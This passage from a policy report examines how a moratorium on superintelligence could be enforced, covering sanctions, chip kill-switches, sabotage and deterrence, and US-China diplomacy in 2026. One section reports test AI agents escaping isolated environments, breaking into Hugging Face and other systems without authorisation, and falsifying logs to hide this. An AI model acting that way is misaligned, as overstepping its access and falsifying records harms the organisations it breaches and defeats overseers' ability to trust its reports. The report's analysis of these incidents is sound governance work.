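For countries outside the treaty, Scher and colleagues would begin with inducements such as security and access to computing for permitted uses. If those failed, members could restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country. That is plausible, because few economies could manage if both cut them off. But sanctions take time to hurt, and a government may decide to endure them, as North Korea has done to keep its nuclear weapons.

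Cutting off a violator's chip supply is a more direct punishment. Because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, a coalition could stop most sales. The embargo would prevent the violator's project from growing, but its existing chips would last for years, and a large cluster could exceed the draft treaty's limit within days.

An embargo could work faster if suppliers could switch off chips they had already sold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes chips that need regular cryptographic authorisation to keep running. The paper proposes this feature mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, but suppliers could also punish a government that broke a moratorium by refusing to renew its authorisations. If each authorisation lasted 30 days, for example, all of that government's chips with this feature would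 stop within a month.

Existing chips would need a firmware update first, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install it. The feature couldn't be used against a country that made its own chips. It would also give other countries a reason to develop their own chips, since few governments would want to depend on data centres that a foreign power could turn off.

### What Article XII permits

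Article XII of the draft treaty allows "Protective Actions" when milder measures fail. A member may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or use military force to disable or destroy its hardware. The target may be a government or any other group, inside or outside the treaty. The member needs credible evidence that the target is breaking, or is about to break, the treaty's rules in order to build or deploy superintelligence.

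The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Members should first try steps such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency or when time is short. They must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the threat as a pretext to overthrow a government or take territory. As soon as security permits, a country that acts must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

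A member can do all this without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can punish a member that acted improperly, though the consensus rule would again protect the United States and China. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions. On a plain reading, that promise binds even a member whose data centre has been bombed, and it is hard to imagine a great power keeping it.

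Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to spell it out because a clear threat deters better and because the treaty can then limit the use of force. They are thinking especially of a leader who wrongly believes that superintelligence would benefit his country. The prospect of an air strike might deter him even though the danger of the technology would not. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly developed by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

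MIRI presents the treaty as a way to avoid such attacks. States that understood the danger might use force even without a treaty, and the draft gives them inspections and a way to settle disputes first. The exception for urgent cases weakens this argument, because AI projects can move so quickly that a government could describe almost any violation as urgent and skip those steps.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and governments disagree about how early they may act against a threat. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Members could agree among themselves that Article 51 allows this, but a country that never joined would keep its right not to be attacked.

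### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2023

The best-known earlier version of this idea is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who co-founded the institute whose researchers later drafted the treaty. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted to shut down all the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit training compute, lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

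He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He thought allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

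Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky denied this on Twitter and said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that members should destroy the data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought they should announce this policy well in advance, because unclear warnings about when countries would fight had helped to start both world wars.

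Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that the attack had been unlawful, and knew of no treaty that allowed force against a country outside it that had not attacked first. The Security Council had unanimously condemned the Israeli strike. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan, but he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could carry it out if they decided they wanted to survive.

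His plan would have made violations easier to recognise, because every large cluster would have been shut down and any still operating would have been evidence of a breach. The later draft treaty lets declared data centres keep running existing models, so a government considering an attack on one would have to know what its chips were being used for.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could hold back superintelligence even without a signed agreement. They reject a voluntary moratorium, writing that "treaties will be reneged" without the threat of force. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that are meant to trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

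Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to consider attacking a superintelligence project that might let one country dominate the others. They add that rivals would fear its makers losing control of it. A country that knows this should expect to lose such a project before completing it, and so should not try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

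"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalating series of attacks a state could make on a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model was disappointing. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim might never be sure anyone had interfered. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centres. A state could also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

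For this threat to keep the peace, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project and damage it without starting a general war. They must also understand in advance what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues have suggestions for each of these conditions:

- **Seeing the project:** Governments would spy on one another and use the threat of attack to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually check a site and report only whether it complied.
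- **Being able to damage it:** Rivals would agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation.
- **Avoiding a general war:** Governments would develop more kinds of cyberattack, so that they rarely needed missiles, and would build data centres far from cities.
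- **Knowing the line:** Each side would explain in advance how it would escalate, and would distinguish ordinary AI services from projects that threatened the balance of power.

They doubt that anyone could escape the threat by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

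The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an unmistakable attack after it happens, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack before superintelligence exists, based on an estimate of what a rival's computers might produce. The penalty is also much smaller, since a country that loses a data centre can build another. A government might reasonably accept that risk for a chance of world domination, though it would never risk its cities.

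MAIM is not a moratorium either. It sets no conditions for resuming development, and it targets bids for dominance, so rivals could keep improving their models at a pace that did not alarm the others. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect countries that want better AI to accept more inspection so that others will let them build it.

### Where the threat could fail

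*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) tests these conditions most fully. It compares several possible futures, including one in which countries slow AI by threatening to sabotage one another. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in that future as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and both as low under an agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgments. Both are members of MIRI's governance team, openly favour a halt, and later helped write Article XII.

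They are unsure that rivals could find a suitable red line, which would have to correspond to a real danger and be observable by outsiders. A model's skill at cyberattacks is hard to measure from abroad, and training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of writing the red lines into international agreements. A limit of 10^24 operations would be somewhat arbitrary, but every government would know what the limit was.

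Hidden projects are a more serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That may be true of very large ones, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that smaller ones are much harder to spot. Barnett and Scher add that a large training run might be fairly easy to sabotage, but that rivals could get little warning if a small amount of further training made an existing model dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help if development became less centralised, but inspectors would still need to know which sites to inspect.

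According to Barnett and Scher, companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists and criminals, yet leave them exposed enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. This is difficult because no company can be sure that only the intended governments will exploit a weakness.

A government could also attack an innocent site. In a hypothetical case, intelligence agencies investigate 200 suspicious buildings, one of which contains a secret AI project. Their methods recognise a real project 95 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an innocent site 5 percent of the time. They should expect about ten false accusations (199 × 0.05), so any given accusation would have only about a 9 percent chance of being right. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flagged the site, that chance would rise to about 65 percent. Evidence that justifies an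 inspection may therefore not justify a missile strike. Covert sabotage can lead to false accusations too, because if training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a faulty cooling system and retaliate.

Sabotage may also become less effective with each use. Barnett and Scher point out that a victim can repair each weakness an attacker exploits, until few or no methods remain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on alternatives to an AI race, argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

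A government that saw a rival improving its defences would then have reason to attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples as evidence that fear of a rival can make leaders contemplate extreme measures. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did not attack either country, and both built nuclear weapons.

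Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage and fortifications take years to build. This argument is more convincing for a project that still needs a huge new data centre than for one that can use existing buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a clear series of steps would help each side recognise that an attack was limited. Barnett and Scher agree that clear communication and gradual steps could make the standoff safer, but question whether leaders would destroy data centres in peacetime.

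Despite reservations about deterrence, *Against racing to AGI* treats the threat of sabotage as a promising alternative to racing, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was imminent. It expects the threat to slow progress rather than halt it permanently.

Countries could make the standoff more stable by dismantling data centres and chip factories, which would lengthen breakout time. They might also have to delete any AI system able to automate AI research, though Barnett and Scher think it would be hard to verify that every copy was gone. They acknowledge that a standoff with these limits and inspections would resemble a halt by agreement. Barnett and Scher still prefer an explicit halt, because countries that gave up trying to dominate one another might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

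### If a small state breaks the halt

Imagine that the United States and China have both joined a moratorium. A small state without nuclear weapons has smuggled in 20,000 H100-equivalents and started a secret training run. At the speed and 40 percent use assumed earlier, it can perform

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second.

The state would pass the draft treaty's limit in about a day and a half, almost certainly before anyone noticed. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would require, but if experts considered a model dangerous once its developers had used 10^26 operations, the state would need about 145 days to reach that point. If an informant exposed the project on day 45, other countries would have 100 days to stop it.

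That is enough time to try several measures. The coalition could publish its evidence, demand an inspection and threaten to cut off trade. It could stop further chip deliveries and perhaps disable some chips already delivered. If the government still refused, a cyberattack on the cooling system might interrupt the run for a few weeks and give sanctions more time to work. Bombing would remain a last resort.

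*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the threat of force might be enough. If the major powers all believed that their survival depended on stopping superintelligence, and said so clearly, even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. The page accepts that the powers might still have to use military force, and even fight a war if the violator escalated.

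The coalition's strength would depend on the United States and China continuing to cooperate. If one of them protected the violator, it could keep trade open, supply replacement chips and make an attack far more dangerous. Even without such protection, some small states could retaliate, as North Korea could with its artillery before it had a nuclear bomb.

Bombing the data centre might not end the project either. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training so that they can continue after a fault. If the government had moved a recent copy elsewhere, it could resume training on other chips. The coalition would need inspectors to find out whether it had done so, but the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites ended inspections there.

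### If a nuclear power breaks it

Now suppose the violator is a nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council. It expels the inspectors and uses 500,000 H100-equivalents from its declared data centres. These could perform 10^26 operations in less than six days, and the draft treaty's procedure for requesting an explanation would take five of those days. A real project would probably take much longer, because its developers would have to run experiments and correct mistakes, but other countries could not count on that delay.

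| Response | Small state | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Helps others unite against it | It may not be hiding anything |
| Sanctions | Severe if the United States and China both join in | Costly for both sides, and it can veto UN sanctions |
| Cutting off chips | Stops the project from growing | Little effect for years if it has large stocks or its own factories |
| Cyber sabotage | Can delay the project | Can delay the project but invites similar attacks |
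| Air strikes | Possible, at a risk to civilians | Could start a nuclear war |
| Resuming development | Unnecessary if other measures work | Available to its main rival, but ends the moratorium |

Cyber sabotage is the most forceful measure on this list that might not lead to open war. Barnett and Scher cite American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent. Those attacks did not cause a war, but North Korea still built a nuclear arsenal.

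An air strike would make sense only to a government that thought the project extremely dangerous. Suppose that a strike has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and that, if war is avoided, it has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project. Count a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe as equally bad, and let *e* be the chance that the project would cause a catastrophe if nobody interfered. The strike lowers the overall risk only if

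0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × *e* < *e*,

which means that *e* must be above about 16 percent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. With these invented odds, a government that applied that figure to its rival's project would not attack. One that put the danger at 50 percent would, and so might one that feared foreign domination as much as extinction. The violator would have to guess which kind of government it was facing, and could easily guess wrong.

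Threatening force against a nuclear power therefore works best when the enforcer believes superintelligence is dangerous and can convince the violator that it holds this belief. If the violator also believed that superintelligence would probably kill its own people, it would have little reason to build it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives this as the main reason to expect countries to comply. It accepts that a leader might risk a 5 percent chance of killing everyone for a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power, but argues that the evidence points to near-certain disaster. Many experts think disaster is less likely than that, and a government could choose to listen to them.

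Between the United States and China, then, a moratorium would depend mainly on both governments continuing to prefer it to a race, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Each could threaten to resume its own development, as in Gan's model. Sanctions and sabotage could make a violation slower and more expensive, but they would be unlikely to stop a nuclear power that had decided to finish the project. The other side would then have to choose quickly between risking war and joining the race. Scher and colleagues themselves foresee that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first.

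## The United States and China in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and open a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Neither government accepted a limit on development, although the heads of leading American AI companies had asked for slower progress and two members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

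### Escaped agents and calls for a slowdown

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as searching the internet and running programs. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

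Two other companies reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside evaluators and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access.

Better isolation might have prevented the Meta incident, which began with a human error. The falsified logs are more worrying, because investigators rely on logs to find out what a system has done, as would inspectors checking a moratorium. None of these systems was a superintelligence, and the damage was far less than at Hiroshima, which had led people to consider radical proposals in 1946. But supporters of a slowdown could now cite real events as well as forecasts.

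In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a title similar to that of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter by AI company employees. The head of OpenAI also called for slower development, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Some insiders, including Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, went further and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity if nobody reined it in, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

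The company heads wanted a slower pace rather than a moratorium. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety methods improve. The article adds that these companies' valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs. Senator Bernie Sanders's office complained that major companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise.

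A company that slowed down alone would probably lose customers and staff to its competitors, so its leaders have a reason to want a rule that binds everyone. A slowdown could also benefit companies that are already ahead, which gives outsiders some reason to be suspicious when company leaders ask for one.

The warnings continued after the autumn's diplomacy. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*. VOA reported that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than them in every field. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", but the passages VOA quoted do not call for a halt.

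### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei also wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He argued that a lead would give them room to slow down.

Finke estimates that the American lead is seven months. If that is right, American companies could spend three months on safety work while Chinese companies continued at full speed, lose up to three months of their lead, and still be ahead. A larger lead would let them pause for longer. The plan does not depend on Chinese consent, so it would be useful if talks failed.

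The same plan includes both a request that China slow down and a promise to keep it behind. China's foreign ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told CBS News that China's government sees the idea of a slowdown as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

China had little reason to think that the United States would give up its lead voluntarily. The American government restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, although it licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 created a similar problem by reassuring Americans that they would still be in a favourable position if international control collapsed. Such reassurance can make restraint more acceptable in one country while leading its rival to suspect a trap.

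Amodei was speaking for a company, and Trump was at least as hostile to a slowdown as the Chinese government was. In mid-September Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. He thought a slowdown would help China, while Chinese officials thought it would help the United States. Both could be right, depending on the plan. If only American companies slowed down, China would catch up, but if everyone stopped at once, the United States would keep better models.

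A treaty could reduce the Chinese objection by letting each country develop AI up to the same limit before stopping. The United States would then have to accept losing its lead, which Amodei and Trump both wanted to avoid.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed that the United States act first. Sanders' office announced their plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

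The main provisions below come from accounts in The Standard, Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Subject | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A permanent ban on developing or deploying it |
| AI trained with at least 10^25 operations | No training, modification or fine-tuning, and no deployment of unreleased systems, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set safety rules |
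| Advanced AI after the pause | Companies need a charter, must submit plans before development and need approval before public release |
| Individuals | Fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless breaches of certain provisions; a 10-year ban from the industry in other cases |
| Other countries | The new department works with the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence |

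The ban on superintelligence goes further than a moratorium because it has no conditions for ending. The pause on advanced AI is a moratorium in the usual sense, and it ends when regulators are ready. Ending the pause does not require scientists to agree that superintelligence would be safe, because superintelligence would remain illegal.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording might also have banned AGI. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system also counts as superintelligence if it can destroy or disempower humanity, whatever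 its performance on other tasks.

Regulators could not safely test for destructive ability, just as inspectors could not under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Performance relative to humans is easier to measure, but regulators would still have to choose the tasks and decide how many count as "most".

The bill also deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar described this as a ban, but Stan reports that the bill's summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill banned every model that could deceive someone in a test, it might cover models already on sale. Casar also said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves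 without human input. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before this becomes possible.

The threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times the limit in their treaty. At the speed and 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 29 days to reach it, while one with 1,000 would take more than nine months. Breaking the rule within a few months would therefore require a facility close to the size that satellites can detect. But satellite images would not show whether a facility was carrying out a forbidden training run or running a released model, which is permitted, so a foreign government would have to trust American regulators or send its own inspectors.

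The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If better methods kept reducing the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three annually, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two to keep covering the same capability. The second figure is almost as low as the limit in the draft treaty, and hidden projects would be harder to find at that level.

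The government could dissolve companies that broke the rules, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These penalties could deter American executives but would not affect a laboratory in Shanghai. For other countries, the sponsors' summary proposes agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls.

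Critics object that an American law could give foreign developers an advantage. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relied on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China doesn't pause.

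The pause could also easily last longer than the six months or so that Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need to catch up. Congress would have to fund a new department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and its staff would have to write the rules.

A unilateral American halt might still help diplomacy. If American companies had already stopped, Chinese officials would find it harder to describe an international halt as a plan to preserve American dominance. Nixon also renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty banning them, but the United States gave up little by doing so, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty anyway.

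Several employees of AI companies supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should take the gamble. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

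In September, a British legislator also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence. Individual members introduce such bills on their own initiative, and few become law without government support. A British ban could affect Google DeepMind's laboratories in London, but its American parent company could continue the work elsewhere.

### After the November elections

The American bills were unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans, and neither had left committee by December. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

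Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda on its first day in control. TechRadar reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January. Democratic committee chairs could then hold hearings and arrange votes that Republican leaders might have refused.

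Passing the bill would be much harder. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so supporters would need many Republican votes. The bill's charters would be compulsory licences that companies need before releasing new models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 includes measures to address national security risks but rules out such licences, as The Standard notes.

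Local communities held about 45 votes on data centres in November and passed about 33 restrictions. According to Landes, people were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results do not show that voters want to ban superintelligence. Local opposition could slow data centre construction, but it would not give Congress a mandate for an agreement with China.

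Some members of Congress want to start with a more limited agreement than a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". This would not halt development, but inspectors could gain experience before anyone had to rely on them to enforce a halt. The missile treaties developed in a similar way.

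### Weapons, growth and winning

Trump's objections to international control go beyond this bill. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In Shenzhen two months later, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also thought, however, that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

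In New York he also promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He had just ordered his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake, so he may have meant AI in general rather than systems that exceed human ability. Common Dreams concluded that he seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning. The new usage could complicate negotiations, because American officials might think a treaty against "superintelligence" would ban all AI.

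Trump's stated reasons were mostly about growth and winning. He expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that rushed regulations would make the United States lose the race to China, which would threaten every American. In the remark CBS News quoted, he did not say whether the threat was military or economic.

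Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather have "American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". This is the argument from military rivalry in its simplest form. It assumes that someone will build the weapons, which leaves out the possibility that both countries might agree not to. Cruz was also talking about autonomous weapons, which could exist without superintelligence.

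A government's motive affects what a moratorium could offer it. If the United States mainly feared Chinese weapons, it could accept a halt once inspectors had shown that China had stopped too. If it mainly wanted economic growth, it would give up some growth even if everyone complied, although it could still profit from existing models and specialised systems. A treaty that treats both sides equally cannot satisfy a president who wants to win the race. Military fear may therefore be the easiest motive to address, if inspections work.

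Public speeches are weak evidence of motive. Trump was also addressing American voters and may have wanted a stronger position before Xi's visit that week. Leia Wang told CBS News that American officials recognise the risks of AI but think first about technological competition when they deal with China. Still, nobody in Trump's government publicly offered an American halt in exchange for a Chinese one.

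China's leaders talk more about the dangers. In June Xi warned of a "loss of control" over AI, and in July he said countries must work together to keep it under human control. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote that the hidden danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". According to Leia Wang, many Chinese companies agree that AI needs regulation.

None of this commits China to a halt. Xi's statements about keeping AI under human control are compatible with building better models as fast as possible. Chinese officials have said less in public about AI weapons or about winning a race. Their stated complaint is about fairness, since they think the United States wants to use safety as a reason to keep China behind. Better terms might answer that complaint, but officials could also be making it simply because they want to catch up.

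In a February essay, Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that both countries would be safer with restraint, but that each speeds up to avoid becoming the other's victim. His description fits a trust dilemma equally well, because fear of the other country is the only reason he gives for building. Trump's remarks about winning sound more like a prisoner's dilemma.

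Trump and Xi may also disagree about who is likely to win. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Trump believes his lead is safe and Xi believes he can close it, each has a reason to keep competing. At least one of them would be wrong, but they might not find out which until one country had built something dangerous.

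### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments made slow progress at first. After the Beijing summit in May, China said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump acknowledged that they had discussed "guardrails", but the White House did not confirm any new talks, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute.

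The White House announced an agreement late on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. According to its fact sheet, the two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials before the summit.

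The announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

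Triolo also said that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, since otherwise it might not know about them. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials could see the damage but might not know whether the American government had ordered it. Washington could use the channel to say that the shutdown was an accident, identify the company and explain how to stop the agent. Chinese officials might then decide not to retaliate.

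They would also know that a government responsible for a deliberate attack could send the same message. To convince them, the United States might have to share records of what the agent had done and how it worked, which could reveal weaknesses in American systems. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in arms control. Triolo likewise thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Even an honest government could be wrong about the cause if the agent had falsified its logs, as agents reportedly did in the attack on Hugging Face.

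The channel also depends on governments admitting to embarrassing accidents. A government running a secret AI project would have as much reason to hide an accident as Soviet officials had after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

An incident channel may therefore be more useful for avoiding war than for enforcing a moratorium. Under the system of mutual threats proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a failed training run could look like sabotage, and a quick conversation might prevent retaliation. But neither government would learn from the channel what the other was training, and the agreement announced in September did not limit the size or capability of models. The only other reported result from Shenzhen on military AI was the unwritten understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions.

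### Two assessments of the talks

More hopeful experts think the two governments have to learn to discuss AI before they can negotiate limits on it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought later agreements could build on even a modest one. Other experts said that exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices would show that both governments were serious.

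McGuire is more doubtful. He thinks the competition is too close for cooperation to be easy, and that the limited results of the September summit may already be near the most the relationship allows. He still considers talks worthwhile because they could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

The channel falls short of even the first steps that Scher and colleagues suggested towards a treaty, because the September announcement contained no promise of restraint or mention of tracking chips. But if both governments made companies report incidents so that the channel could work, they would learn more about projects in their own countries, which would help them carry out a later agreement.

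Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, wants cooperation but told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or a grand agreement might not be the best way to engage China's companies and government. She suggested sharing good practice in cybersecurity, preventing terrorists from misusing AI, and holding lower-level government talks on technical details. Both countries could take these steps without giving up anything in the AI race, which makes them easier to agree on but less relevant to a moratorium.

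Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would continue to develop AI but reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. This avoids the problem of verification, because neither country's safety work depends on the other keeping a promise.

Parallel work could make a later moratorium easier or harder. If both governments concluded from the research that they could not control superintelligence, they would have less reason to build it, and their prisoner's dilemma might become a trust dilemma. If they concluded that they probably could control it, building it would look more attractive. In the worked example earlier, a fall in the perceived risk to a lone builder from 5 to 3 percent was enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Safety research that made superintelligence somewhat less dangerous could thus weaken the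 case for stopping, even if most people still found the remaining danger unacceptable.

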